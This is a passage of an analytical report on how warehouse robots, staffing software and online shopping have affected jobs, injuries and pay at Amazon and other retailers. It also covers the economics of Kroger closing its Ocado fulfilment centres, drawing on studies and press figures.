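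Four months later, on February 25, 2026, Amazon added a note that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations but would keep using the underlying technology. Amazon gave no reason in the note. It had developed Blue Jay in just over a year, compared with three years or more for earlier arms, so it may have tested Blue Jay in a real warehouse at an earlier stage of development than those arms.

### Software that moves the workers

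Warehouses can also save labour hours without automating any picking or packing. Suppose 20 pickers each pick 170 items an hour and 20 packers can each pack 200. The pickers supply 3,400 items an hour, but the packers could handle 4,000, so the packers are idle 15 percent of the time. If a manager moves one packer to picking, the warehouse ships 3,570 items an hour with the same 40 people.

Amazon is testing software that recommends moving warehouse workers to busier areas, as Business Insider first reported in June 2026 from internal documents. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), the tool, Full Facility Load Balancing, checks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers who could move. The documents included projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. Amazon called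 the figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

Seven million hours equals about 3,400 full-time jobs, or roughly 0.2 percent of Amazon's worldwide workforce of more than 1.5 million. Even if the projection were right, the effect on the company's total hours would be small. Workers would notice the software mainly through more frequent moves and less idle time.

Amazon had already tried this with AutoFlow, a system that updated its recommendations every 15 minutes. In 2019 it told managers at a warehouse near Seattle to follow them. At first the software overreacted to small changes in demand, sending people to new stations and back a couple of hours later, according to BloombergQuint. Managers have repeatedly overridden or switched off the newer tools, saying that they also overreact to brief slowdowns, and Amazon has planned stricter enforcement, according to Shopifreaks'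 *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026). Amazon will not achieve much of any projected saving until managers follow the recommendations.

### The work that remains

People at a robotic site still grasp most products, check incoming goods, pack, and load trucks. When loading, they have to fit parcels of different sizes into the trailer without wasting space, though Amazon is looking into automating this too, according to Stenlund. Others look after the machines. Fallen products, spills and broken drive units can block a robot floor, and staff may have to close off a large area before they can safely enter it.

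Amazon says its newer, more automated sites have about 30 percent more skilled jobs in areas such as engineering and maintenance. This could still be a small number of people. If 5 percent of workers at an older site had such jobs, a 30 percent increase would raise the share to 6.5 percent.

Pickers often need less skill than before. At the retailer Kowalski studied, they could start working with robots after an hour of instruction, whereas carts and conveyors took several weeks to learn, partly because workers had to know where everything was. Quick training helps a warehouse hire for the Christmas peak, but it also makes each worker easier to replace.

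#### Injuries

Robots should make picking safer by removing long walks and heavy lifting, but they could also make it more harmful by speeding up repetitive work. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found evidence of both when they compared Amazon fulfilment centres with and without robots. Their data covered more than 140 warehouses, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Severe injuries, which made people miss work, were 40 percent lower at the robotic sites. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and strains that often led to lighter duties but no missed work, were 77 percent higher.

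Whether total injuries rose depends on how common each kind was to begin with. If a site had 100 severe injuries a year without robots, it would have 60 with them. A 77 percent rise in non-severe injuries would outweigh that fall of 40 only if the site started with more than about 52 non-severe injuries a year.

Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the increase in non-severe injuries to the faster pace of work. The increase was sharpest in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays. They also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites described the job as less exhausting but more repetitive, and some said they burned out or "zoned out".

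The study can't prove that robots caused these differences, because Amazon chose which sites got robots, and those sites may also differ in their buildings, products or managers. Whether an injury counts as severe also depends partly on the employer. If robotic sites have more seated or light work to offer, an injured employee who would have stayed at home elsewhere may keep working, and the same sprain would count as non-severe. This could explain some of both results even if robots didn't change how often people got hurt.

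Other comparisons conflict. Reveal, an investigative news organisation, found that serious injury rates were 50 percent higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses between 2016 and 2019, according to Engadget. Amazon claims its robotic sites had 8.5 percent fewer injuries than its other sites in 2023, according to Fortune (2024). Reveal's figure would be easier to reconcile with the study if Reveal counted injuries that led to light duty as serious. As far as the press accounts show, neither figure adjusts for a site's age, size or type of goods, so both are weaker evidence than the study.

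#### Job quality

Kowalski's survey is better suited to comparing jobs because all the fulfilment centres belonged to one retailer and handled the same products with the same procedures. In 2022 and 2023, Kowalski surveyed 1,506 hourly workers at 16 sites, with response rates of 52 to 58 percent. Workers at robotic sites reported less control over their tasks, less variety and less support from supervisors and colleagues than workers at sites with carts. They were also less satisfied, more worried about losing their jobs and more likely to want to leave. Their answers were similar to those of workers at conveyor sites.

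Pickers who worked with robots did not find the job physically easier than pickers at the cart sites did, even though the robots did the hauling. Wages did not differ significantly between the three kinds of site, so any gain in speed did not bring pickers with robots higher hourly pay.

Conditions were worst at the goods-to-person stations, where workers have only a few feet to move in. These workers reported higher physical demands, less support, more alienation and a stronger wish to quit than people who used mobile robots in the aisles. The design that removes the most walking seems to leave the least attractive job, at least at this company.

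The survey covered each site only once, so Kowalski could not track how the same jobs changed as robots arrived. Kowalski found little sign that the retailer had put robots in places where jobs were already worse, but 16 sites are too few to rule it out. The results also may not apply to Amazon, where some workers who had tried both kinds of site preferred the robotic one.

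## Have robots reduced employment in warehouses?

Robots have very probably cut the number of workers a warehouse needs per parcel, but warehouses employ far more people than before the robots arrived. Amazon had about 154,000 employees in 2014, two years after it bought its first robot maker, and 1,576,000 at the end of 2025. Its workforce has hardly changed since 2021, though the number of robots has kept rising.

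### Three measures of warehouse employment

Workers per parcel, workers per site and total workers can move in different directions, because each depends on something besides the robots:

Total workers = parcels × workers per parcel = sites × workers per site

In the invented example below, a retailer installs robots while its business doubles and it opens many small sites.

| | Before | After | Change |
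|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels a day | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | +100% |
| Workers per 1,000 parcels | 10 | 7.5 | −25% |
| Sites | 10 | 30 | +200% |
| Workers per site | 1,000 | 500 | −50% |
| Total workers | 10,000 | 15,000 | +50% |

Staffing per site halved, yet the retailer created 5,000 jobs, so two accurate reports could give opposite impressions of the effect on employment. Only workers per parcel measures displacement. At the old rate, two million parcels would have needed 20,000 workers, so the retailer employs 5,000 fewer people than it would have without the change, although nobody lost a job.

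### Amazon's robots and employees

The table combines robot counts from press reports with the year-end employee numbers in Amazon's annual reports. The robot counts up to 2019 come from Fortune (2019), the 2018 employee number from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), and the latest employee number from Amazon's *Form 10-K* (2026).

| Year | Robots | Employees | Robots per 1,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
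| 2014 | 15,000 | 154,100 | about 100 |
| 2018 | about 100,000 | 647,500 | about 150 |
| 2019 | over 200,000 | 798,000 | about 250 |
| 2025 | over 1,000,000 | 1,576,000 | about 630 |

The columns are not perfectly comparable. The early robot counts cover drive units in US warehouses, while the one million figure includes every type of robot. The employee numbers include office staff and shop staff at Whole Foods, the grocery chain Amazon bought in 2017, but leave out contractors and temporary staff.

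Amazon's robots and workforce grew together for years. In the Los Angeles Times article *Amazon robots speed customer orders but may lead to fewer workers* (2014), an Amazon executive named Clark said automation had not reduced staffing at newer warehouses because the company was growing so quickly. That remained a fair description until 2021, when Amazon had about 1,608,000 employees. In 2025 it had 2 percent fewer, although its sales had kept growing.

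Robots are only one possible reason for the flat employment. Amazon hired very heavily during the pandemic, so some of the flat period may be a correction. It has also cut office jobs, including roughly 14,000 in October 2025, or about 4 percent of its corporate workforce (Del Rey, 2025, *Amazon’s layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question*). That implies around 350,000 corporate employees and 1.2 million in warehouses, transport and shops.

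### Why parcels per employee rose so fast

Amazon itself shipped about 175 parcels per employee in 2015 and about 3,870 in 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal calculation republished in To Vima's *Amazon is on the cusp of using more robots than humans*. The Journal treats the rise as a sign of higher productivity.

The 22-fold increase in parcels per employee over nine years is far too large to be mainly the effect of robots. Amazon had about 230,000 employees at the end of 2015, so 175 parcels each comes to roughly 40 million, or one for every eight Americans. Amazon's customers ordered far more than that. The measure leaves out parcels delivered by carriers such as UPS, which delivered most of the parcels that Amazon packed in those years.

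Suppose a retailer with 1,000 employees packs a million parcels a year and delivers 100,000 of them itself. It then pays contractors to deliver another 700,000. Since the contractors' drivers don't count as employees, deliveries per employee rise from 100 to 800, even though nobody in the warehouse works any faster. Amazon has made this kind of change on a huge scale, and the published figures don't show how much of the increase in its deliveries per employee could be due to robots.

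### Why the average site has fewer workers

The Journal also found that Amazon had about 670 employees per facility in 2024, the lowest average in 16 years. CRE Daily's *Warehouse Automation Driving Amazon's Robotic Workforce* describes charts showing that the average has been falling since 2020. The Journal had to estimate the number of facilities. If its estimate was off by up to 10 percent, the true average would be between about 610 and 740.

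Dividing Amazon's workforce by 670, the average number of employees per facility, gives about 2,300 facilities. Most must be much smaller than a fulfilment centre, which can have several thousand employees. Many are last-mile sites, where staff sort parcels for local delivery. Del Rey notes that the growth of these sites accounts for at least some of the fall in the average. Amazon also told the Journal that its newer same-day delivery sites need fewer people.

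Opening small sites can greatly lower a company's average number of workers per site, even without robots. If a company has 100 fulfilment centres with 3,000 workers each and 100 delivery stations with 200 each, the average is 1,600. Opening another 100 delivery stations of the same size adds 20,000 jobs but lowers the average to about 1,130. A useful comparison would track fulfilment centres separately from delivery stations, but Amazon doesn't publish staffing by type of site.

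### Staffing at individual warehouses

Figures for single sites avoid mixing large and small buildings, but they come from Amazon or its internal documents, and none compares measured employment at the same warehouse before and after it introduced robots.

| Site | Staffing | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Shreveport, Louisiana, a new site | A quarter fewer workers in 2024 than without automation; about half as many expected later | Internal documents, seen by reporters |
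| | 2,500 workers when fully running | Amazon |
| Stone Mountain, Georgia, an existing site | About 4,000 workers before conversion; up to 1,200 fewer afterwards | Internal projection, seen by reporters |
| Tracy, California, a new site | About 1,000 at opening in 2023; over 3,000 in 2026 | Amazon |

#### Shreveport

Amazon's Shreveport warehouse, the model for its next generation of warehouses, has about 1,000 robots. Outsource Accelerator, summarising a New York Times report, says the site ran with a quarter fewer workers than it would have needed without automation. Notebookcheck describes the same figure as a comparison with similar warehouses that lack the robots. Shreveport never operated without robots, so the figure depends on an estimate of how many people an ordinary warehouse would have needed.

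Amazon expects the site to employ 2,500 people once it is fully running, according to The Robot Report. The robots replaced about 830 jobs there if that is a quarter fewer than at an ordinary site, or 2,500 jobs if it is half as many. Local employment statistics would show only the jobs Amazon added when it opened the warehouse.

Two other Amazon figures for Shreveport are easy to confuse with labour savings. Orders take up to 25 percent less time to process, but this measures how long a parcel spends in the building, not how long people work on it. Amazon was also aiming for a 25 percent improvement in its cost to serve customers at peak periods, a measure that would include costs other than wages.

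#### Stone Mountain

Stone Mountain is the more useful case because Amazon is installing robots in a warehouse that already has about 4,000 workers. Amazon expected the refitted site to handle 10 percent more items with as many as 1,200 fewer employees, according to an internal analysis reported by the New York Times and quoted by apicciano in *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*.

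At the upper end of that projection, 2,800 people would handle 10 percent more items than 4,000 did. Staff per item would fall by about 36 percent, compared with a 30 percent cut in headcount. At that level of staffing per item, the site would need to handle 57 percent more items than before the refit to keep all 4,000 workers.

Amazon said the final headcount might change and that some refitted warehouses would gain staff. According to the documents, the site would also rely more on temporary workers. If Amazon hires them through agencies, its own employee count would fall more sharply than the hours worked there.

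Amazon plans to make the reduction mainly by not replacing people who leave, according to Notebookcheck. This could be quick because warehouse staff leave so often. If half the workers at a site of 4,000 leave each year, the company can cut 1,200 jobs in a little over seven months without dismissing anyone. As with cashiers, the people affected are those who would otherwise have been hired.

#### Tracy

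Amazon's Tracy warehouse, which has hundreds of robots, grew from 1,000 to 3,000 workers in three years, but this increase reflects the growth of a new site and doesn't show how robots affected staffing. The warehouse already had robots when it opened with 1,000 workers, and a large warehouse usually takes time to fill with stock and staff. Amazon attributes the increase to demand, according to Stenlund.

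Amazon also says that its newer, more automated sites are about 25 percent more productive. If that means 25 percent more parcels per hour of work, an older warehouse would need about 3,750 people to do the work of 3,000 at Tracy. A site can therefore employ 750 fewer people than an older design would need and still be the fastest-growing employer in its town.

### How much growth offsets the robots?

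If hours per parcel fall by a fraction f, the number of parcels has to rise by a fraction f ÷ (1 − f) to keep total hours the same. The required growth is always larger than the cut. For example, if hours per parcel fall by 50%, the number of parcels has to rise by 100%.

The last column of the table shows how long that growth would take at 6.7 percent a year. The Straits Times' *Amazon to hire over 300,000 workers for holiday season* (2026) reports that Adobe, a software company that tracks online sales, expected US online spending to rise at that rate in November and December 2026.

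| Fall in hours per parcel | Extra parcels needed | Years at 6.7 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 11 percent | 1.6 |
| 20 percent | 25 percent | 3.4 |
| 25 percent (Shreveport in 2024) | 33 percent | 4.4 |
| 36 percent (Stone Mountain, upper projection) | 57 percent | 7.0 |
| 50 percent (Shreveport, later) | 100 percent | 10.7 |

Spending growth includes price rises, so parcel numbers may grow more slowly than spending and the waits could be longer. Amazon may grow faster than the market, which would shorten them. At a single warehouse, a refit that takes a year or two would outpace demand growth in all but the mildest case.

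A whole network needs much less parcel growth than a single warehouse to keep total hours from falling, because a company converts its warehouses a few at a time. If Amazon converts sites handling 10 percent of its parcels each year, and each conversion cuts hours per parcel by 36 percent, hours per parcel across the network fall by only 3.6 percent in the first year. Parcel growth of 3.8 percent is enough to offset that, and with growth of 6.7 percent total hours rise by nearly 3 percent. At the higher growth rate, total hours would fall only if Amazon converted more than about 17 percent of its volume in a year.

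Amazon could displace many workers at individual warehouses for a decade while its total workforce grew tenfold because its growth added more jobs than converting warehouses to robots removed. Total employment could start falling quickly, because converting twice as many warehouses a year, or growing half as fast, would be enough to shrink the workforce even if the robots got no better.

Tye Brady, the chief technologist at Amazon Robotics, told Del Rey that a warehouse with 1,000 employees could have 1,000 or more as the robots spread, and "not less". Brady argued that robots let a site handle more orders, which brings more errors for people to fix and more machines to maintain. This is possible if orders at that site grow fast enough, but the internal projection for Stone Mountain was not based on such growth.

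### The record holiday hiring plan

In October 2026 Amazon announced that it would hire more than 300,000 people for the holiday season, a record and 20 percent more than in 2025, according to Bishop's *Amazon plans record 300k holiday hires* (2026). The company had planned to hire 250,000 in each of the previous three years (Bloomberg, *Amazon Aims to Hire 250,000 Holiday Season Workers, Same as 2024*, 2025). NTD's *Amazon Plans to Hire 250,000 Workers for Holiday Season* gives 150,000 for both 2021 and 2022, but describes those as temporary workers, while the later totals also include full-time and part-time jobs.

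Other employers were much less eager to hire. Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks hiring and layoffs, expected US retailers to hire fewer than 450,000 seasonal workers, the fewest since 2008, and logistics companies to hire about as many as they did in 2025.

The plan shows that a company with a million robots still needs hundreds of thousands of extra people at its busiest time. This makes economic sense because a robot bought for a six-week peak would stand idle for much of the year, while an employer can end a temporary contract in January.

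The announcement of 300,000 hires is weak evidence that Amazon's workforce is growing, because it gives gross hires and doesn't include how many people will leave. Del Rey has reported that some Amazon teams warned of running out of people to hire, partly because warehouse workers quit or lost their jobs so quickly. If 5 percent of a million warehouse workers leave each month, the company has to hire 150,000 people in three months to keep its workforce the same size.

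A 20 percent rise in seasonal hiring can come from a much smaller rise in orders if everything else stays fixed. Suppose permanent staff and robots can process 1,000 parcels an hour and the peak brings 1,400, leaving 400 for seasonal workers. If the peak grows by 6.7 percent, to 1,494, seasonal workers have to handle 494, or 23 percent more.

Some of the extra jobs may also have moved from other companies. UPS has been cutting the number of Amazon parcels it carries to focus on more profitable business, and Amazon may need more people to sort and deliver the parcels UPS no longer takes. These jobs would be new to Amazon but not necessarily to the industry.

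### Do robots create as many jobs as they remove?

Amazon says automation creates jobs for technicians, and it reports 30 percent more skilled jobs at its newer sites. It also says it has trained more than 700,000 workers for better-paid jobs, some of which involve robots. That is the number of people trained, not the number of jobs created by robots.

Suppose an older warehouse has 4,000 workers, of whom 200, or 5 percent, have skilled technical jobs. A robotic warehouse doing the same work with a quarter fewer workers, the reduction given in Amazon's documents for Shreveport, would employ 3,000. If it had 30 percent more skilled technical jobs, it would have 260 of them, a gain of 60. Other jobs would fall from 3,800 to 2,740, a loss of about 18 for each technical job added.

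The 5 percent is a guess, but if 10 percent of the older site's workers had technical jobs, the ratio would still be about nine to one. Amazon's case would be weaker if "30 percent more" refers to the share of skilled jobs and not their number, because the robotic site would then have 195 technical jobs under the same 10 percent assumption, slightly fewer than the older one. The trade publication SCDigest (2025) likewise objects that the new technical work reaches only a small percentage of the people whom robots displace.

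Jobs monitoring warehouse robots can be very good. Neisha Cruz spent five years picking items at an Amazon warehouse in Connecticut and now monitors mobile robots from an office in Arizona, earning about 2.5 times her starting pay, according to To Vima. But she watches robots at sites all over the United States, and work that one person can do remotely for many warehouses will not employ many people at each.

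Warehouse job counts leave out the people who design and build the robots, so they understate the number of new jobs. Still, the robots would not be worth buying if making and maintaining them took as much paid labour as they saved. If robots leave total employment unchanged, growth in orders or spending elsewhere in the economy must make up for the remaining lost jobs.

Amazon employees preparing the Stone Mountain conversion discussed how to "control the narrative" by drawing attention to technician jobs, according to documents that apicciano quotes.

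### Evidence from factories

Economists have studied robots in factories far more thoroughly than robots in warehouses. The warehouse comparisons by Kowalski and by Burtch and colleagues covered injuries and job quality, not staff numbers. The factory studies mainly help show why employment can rise at companies that buy robots but fall overall.

*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) compares Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots with similar ones that did not, using data from 1990 to 2016. Within four years, adopters produced 20 to 25 percent more than they otherwise would have and employed about 10 percent more people. Labour's share of their costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. Companies that did not adopt robots lost a substantial number of jobs, apparently because the adopters took their customers.

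Amazon takes almost 40 cents of every dollar Americans spend online, so part of its growth has come at the expense of other sellers. A study of Amazon's warehouses alone would count the jobs it gained but miss any its competitors lost.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) compares overall employment and wages, between 1990 and 2007, in US local areas whose industries were adopting many robots and areas whose industries were adopting few. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 percent.

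These estimates can't simply be applied to warehouses. If all of Amazon's million robots were in the United States, there would be about six per thousand US workers, and the factory estimate would imply a loss of more than two million jobs, while Amazon has almost 1.2 million US employees (Nusca, 2025, *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots*). The industrial robots in the factory data weld, paint and assemble, whereas a drive unit does a small part of one picker's job. Warehouses also have to be fairly close to their customers, so they are less exposed than factories to foreign competition.

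### The official count of warehouse jobs

Warehousing and storage had a little over 600,000 jobs in 2010, about 1.3 million at the start of 2020 and more than 1.9 million at the peak in 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly survey of employers. The number then fell back. Much as at Amazon, employment grew rapidly while robots were spreading and then stalled.

The similarity is partly inevitable because Amazon is a large part of the industry. The employment numbers can't show whether the fall after 2022 came from robots displacing workers faster than orders grew or from the end of a pandemic boom in which warehouses hired more people than they needed.

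The series also leaves out warehouse workers hired through temporary staffing agencies, because statisticians count them under the agency's industry. A warehouse that replaces 500 of its own employees with agency workers therefore appears to have lost 500 jobs. Jacobin's *A Sober Look at Amazon’s Automation Drive* (2025) predicts closer surveillance and more insecure work at Amazon rather than a sudden collapse in its workforce. If that is right, the official count of warehouse jobs could fall even while people worked as many hours in warehouses as before.

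## Did online shopping move jobs from shops to warehouses?

Online shopping has cut shop workers' hours and created warehouse jobs, but the new jobs are often in different places and go to different people. US studies consistently find that a new fulfilment centre raises warehouse employment where it opens, but their estimates differ on how many shop jobs it eliminates and whether total employment rises.

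An online order removes checkout work but adds picking, packing and delivery. If a customer orders 50 grocery items online instead of taking them to a staffed checkout, the shop saves about six minutes of cashier time at the speeds Gong and Png measured in Singapore. An employee who collects 100 items an hour from the shelves needs 30 minutes to pick the order. A thousand such orders a week would free about 100 cashier hours and require 500 picking hours.

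When customers stop using a shop altogether, it needs less shelf filling and sales help as well as less checkout work. Bauer and Fernández Guerrico (2023), in *Effects of E-commerce on Local Labor Markets*, calculate that traditional retailers employed about three times as many people per dollar of sales as online retailers in 2010, and three and a half times as many in 2017. These ratios exaggerate the difference because they leave out workers at the warehouse and delivery companies that online retailers rely on.

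A modest loss of sales can also close a shop. Suppose the hypothetical supermarket with sales of $700,000 a week makes a profit of 2 percent, or $14,000, and loses 25 cents of profit for each dollar of lost sales. If 4 percent of its sales move to an online seller, its weekly profit falls by half, to $7,000. If 8 percent move, its profit falls to zero. Closing would remove the tills that served the other 92 percent of sales, although some of those customers would go to another shop, which would then need more cashier hours.

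Online sales rose from 11.4 percent of US retail sales in 2019 to 13.3 percent in 2021, according to *Creative Destruction?* (Chava, Oettl and colleagues, 2023). If total sales had not changed, that shift would have cut sales in shops by 2.1 percent. Cutting retail cashiers in proportion would remove about 64,000 jobs, roughly a fifth of the fall in all cashier jobs between 2019 and 2022. This estimate is rough because total sales grew and the shift was uneven across kinds of shop.

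### What happened near new warehouses

Online sales have grown almost everywhere, so a difference-in-differences study needs an event that affected only some places. Chava and colleagues used the opening of 39 fulfilment centres after 2009 by an unnamed company, evidently Amazon. A nearby centre speeds up delivery, which encourages people to shop online. The researchers had payroll records from 2010 to 2016 for 2.6 million workers at 57 mostly large retailers, about 18 percent of US retail employees. They compared counties where a centre had opened with counties that would get one later, because counties that never got one tended to be poorer and less densely populated.

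*Unfulfilled promises* (2018), from the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, used official employment counts for 1,161 counties from 2001 to 2015. It compared 34 counties that had Amazon centres to the rest, and controlled for national, regional and state-level changes.

Online sellers with no premises in a state did not have to collect its sales tax, which made their goods cheaper. In 2013 Maine, Minnesota, Missouri and West Virginia passed laws requiring them to collect it. Bauer and Fernández Guerrico compared local labour markets in those four states with those in nine states that passed no such law, from 2010 to 2016. These laws made online shopping less attractive, so the signs of the results have to be reversed to learn about the effect of its growth.

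Two more studies measured Amazon's effect on total employment. *The Local Economic Impacts of Amazon* (Cunningham, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, examined large US metropolitan areas between 2009 and 2019. *How Amazon Shapes Local Labour Markets* (Tramontano, Cirillo and Guarascio, 2025) used income tax records to study 37 Amazon openings in Italy.

| Study | Shop jobs | Warehouse and delivery jobs | All jobs | Pay |
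|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chava and colleagues | −2.1% per shop; −0.6% to −2.6% in the county | +14% to +19% in the county | Not the main focus | Shop workers' income −2.4% |
| Economic Policy Institute | Not separated | About +30% after two years | No detectable rise | Warehouse pay −1.7% to +0.5% |
| Bauer and Fernández Guerrico (online goods become dearer) | Warehouse clubs and supercentres +8%; other shops −2% | −10% | Not the main focus | Warehouse and delivery pay −5.9%; no clear change for shops |
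| Cunningham | Smaller share of employment | Larger share of employment | Employment rate +1.0 point | Average weekly wages +0.7% |
| Tramontano and colleagues | Not separated | Not separated | −3.6% after four years | Pay per head −3.3% after four years |

#### Shops cut hours more than wages

The 2.4 percent fall in shop workers' income came almost entirely from hourly staff, who lost about $825 a year. In a stricter comparison that allowed for each company's own changes over time, Chava and colleagues found that hourly workers' hours fell by 1.2 percent while their hourly rate did not change. As with self-checkout, a count of jobs would not show this loss.

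Average employment at shops also fell by about 36 people per 100 shops, and the chance that a shop would close in a given year rose by about three percentage points from 13.6 percent. Small and young shops were the most likely to close.

#### The result depends on the area

Chava and colleagues' estimates imply that a typical county with a fulfilment centre gained about 1,800 to 2,400 transport and warehousing jobs and lost about 200 to 800 retail jobs. Most of the retail estimates for these counties are not statistically significant, so the retail loss could be smaller.

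Retail employment also fell by about 1.1 percent in counties within 100 miles of a centre, but warehouse employment did not rise there. The retail loss is about 50 jobs in a county of average size, so 30 such counties around a centre would together lose about 1,500. That could cancel most or all of the host county's gain. A study of the host county alone would therefore greatly overstate the centre's benefit to employment in the region.

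In their earlier working paper, Chava and colleagues estimated a very different total, with a loss of 938 retail jobs per county per quarter and a gain of 256 in transport and warehousing. The published abstract omits these figures, which do not match the published estimates for host counties. The published estimates are the better guide, but they don't establish the net effect on jobs across the region.

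#### Why "no new jobs" is a weak finding

The Economic Policy Institute found that a new centre added about 1,300 warehouse jobs but did not raise total private employment. It suggests job losses elsewhere probably offset the gain, but accepts that the gain may be too small to detect.

The paper's figures make the second explanation plausible. Warehousing made up about 1 percent of private employment in these counties before a centre opened, so a 30 percent rise in warehousing adds only about 0.3 percent to all private jobs. Ordinary changes in a county's economy can easily hide an increase that small. The warehouse estimate is also uncertain, since the rise after two years could be anywhere from 14 to 89 percent in the version that controls for changes in each state.

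Amazon has claimed that its investments created 200,000 jobs outside the company. The Economic Policy Institute's reply, *EPI responds to Amazon’s claims that their fulfillment centers raise local employment*, objects that the number seems to come from an input-output model. Such a model assumes that spending in a county creates further jobs, so it cannot test whether Amazon's spending did.

Oxford Economics' *The Socioeconomic Impacts of Amazon Investments on local communities* (2025) compared counties where Amazon had added at least 1,000 jobs in a year with counties that had no such investment. Five years later, unemployment was 0.37 percentage points lower and average weekly wages were 2.6 percent higher, according to Amazon. Amazon equates the fall in unemployment with nearly 12,000 people, but that would require a labour force of about 3.2 million. Few counties are close to that size,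 so the figure can hardly describe a typical one.

#### Other reasons the studies differ

Cunningham's result is the most favourable to Amazon, partly because a metropolitan area includes many of the commuters who work at a warehouse. But in an area with a million people of working age, a rise of one percentage point in the employment rate equals 10,000 jobs, more than a single fulfilment centre provides. Later warehouses and growth in other industries must account for some of the rise, and Amazon may also have chosen areas that were about to grow.

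Tramontano and colleagues found job losses mainly around delivery stations, which compete with many city shops and employ few people. Fulfilment centres, which are usually farther from cities, were less strongly linked to job losses. Towns with fulfilment centres gained people earning under €26,000 a year and lost people earning over €55,000.

The tax study is the hardest to reconcile with the others. When online goods became more expensive, supercentres gained jobs and delivery work shrank, as expected, but other shops also lost jobs. Bauer and Fernández Guerrico suggest that customers who gave up online shopping went to supercentres instead, and while there bought things they used to buy in smaller shops. If so, cheap online goods would hurt supercentres and help smaller shops. Chava and colleagues did find that workers in general merchandise shops lost more income than average, but also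 that small shops closed most often. Only four states in the tax study changed their law, and its estimates are sensitive to even slight differences in the trends those states were already following.

### Do the same people move?

None of these studies followed individual workers from shops into warehouses. Chava and colleagues kept only workers with a single employer during the period, so their sample would exclude anyone who moved from a shop to a warehouse. Employment can also move between industries without anyone changing jobs, if school leavers who would once have worked in a shop start in a warehouse instead.

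The move looks easiest for younger workers. Cunningham found that they accounted for most of the shift from retail to warehousing, and that the employment gains went mainly to people without a college degree. Among hourly shop workers in host counties, those over 64 lost 3.6 percent of their income, compared with 2.1 percent for those under 25 and 1.0 percent for those aged 25 to 34. Workers with the shortest time at their employer lost 3.3 percent, three times as much as those who had been there longest.

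Chava and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women in the income they lost. The new jobs may still go to people other than those who lost shop work, because women hold most US cashier jobs and men hold most warehouse jobs.

Distance is another obstacle. A shop worker who lives 80 miles from a new centre may lose hours because of it but is unlikely to commute there.

Warehouse workers earn more than cashiers, partly because they work longer hours. A cashier who works 25 hours a week at the 2025 median wage earns about $395. A stocker or order filler who works 40 hours in a warehouse, at the 2023 average for that industry, earns about $845. The warehouse job is a large raise for someone who wants full-time work, but it isn't an option for a student or parent who can only work 25 hours. The part-time workers least able to make the change also lost the most, about 2.5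 percent of their income, compared with 1 percent for full-time workers.

The published county estimates also suggest that the new jobs paid less than existing ones in transport and warehousing. Employment in the sector rose by 14 to 19 percent, but total wages rose by only 10 to 12 percent. If existing workers' pay did not change, the new jobs paid about two-thirds of the sector's average. That average includes lorry drivers and other better-paid staff, and the new jobs may have had shorter hours.

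Chava and colleagues could not see whether shop workers made up their lost hours with a second job, so they looked at credit records. In host counties, the share of hourly workers at least 90 days late on a credit card payment rose by 0.6 percentage points among those already using much of their credit limit, but did not rise among the others. Some workers, then, did not find enough other work to replace the hours they had lost.

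### Who picks online groceries?

Supermarkets can have employees collect online orders from shop shelves or build automated centres. The best-known supplier of such centres is Ocado, a British company whose robots fetch goods from a storage grid. Collecting orders from shelves requires little new equipment but a lot of picking time. Automated centres reduce that time but cost much more to build and run.

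Fulfilment cost per order = picking wages per order + fixed weekly cost ÷ orders per week

Ocado's fees give an idea of the fixed cost of an automated warehouse. When the US supermarket chain Kroger decided to close three of its Ocado centres, Ocado expected to lose about $50 million in fees in its 2026 financial year, according to The Spokesman-Review. That is about $320,000 a week for each centre, not including the cost of the building or energy.

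The table combines this fee with invented picking speeds. An order has 50 items, and pickers earn $18 an hour. In a shop they pick 100 items an hour, so an order takes 30 minutes and costs $9.00 in wages. In a centre they pick 250 an hour, so it takes 12 minutes and costs $3.60.

| Orders a week at the centre | Ocado's fee per order | Cost per order at the centre | Cost per order in shops |
|---|---|---|---|
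| 20,000 | $16.00 | $19.60 | $9.00 |
| 40,000 | $8.00 | $11.60 | $9.00 |
| 60,000 | $5.33 | $8.93 | $9.00 |
| 80,000 | $4.00 | $7.60 | $9.00 |

On these assumptions, the centre needs about 59,000 orders a week to match the shops, even though it uses 60 percent less picking labour. The table leaves out delivery, which can put a centre at a further disadvantage because its vans may have to travel farther than a local shop's. It also leaves out some costs of picking in shops, such as those caused by crowded aisles and items that sell out before the picker reaches them.

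#### Why Kroger closed its centres

Kroger began working with Ocado in 2018 and originally committed to 20 automated fulfilment centres, according to Total Retail's *Kroger to Close 3 Automated Delivery Fulfillment Sites, Losing $2.6B*. In late 2025 it announced that it would close its centres in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida in January 2026 and monitor the remaining five (Newsday). It wrote off about $2.6 billion.

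Kroger agreed to pay Ocado $350 million to replace future fees for three centres it was shutting down, according to Automated Warehouse's *Kroger to pay Ocado $350M to shut down three sites*. That is about seven years of the fees Ocado expected to lose, so Kroger probably did not expect the centres to become profitable soon.

Kroger's online sales had grown by more than 10 percent in each of five consecutive quarters, but the business still lost money (WarehouseAutomation.ca's *Why Kroger Is Closing Three of Its Ocado Automated Fulfillment Centers?*). Weak demand for online groceries therefore doesn't explain its decision to close three automated fulfilment centres. Kroger expected its new plan, which relies more on its shops and on outside delivery companies, to improve its online operating profit by about $400 million in 2026. Its interim chief executive, Ronald Sargent, told investors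 that spending on fulfilment centres had left too little money for new shops (Bisnow's *Kroger To Pay $350M To Close Robotic Warehouses*). The centres may have had too few orders, or they may have been too expensive even when busy. Kroger's explanation is consistent with both, and the number of orders at each centre would be needed to tell which is right.

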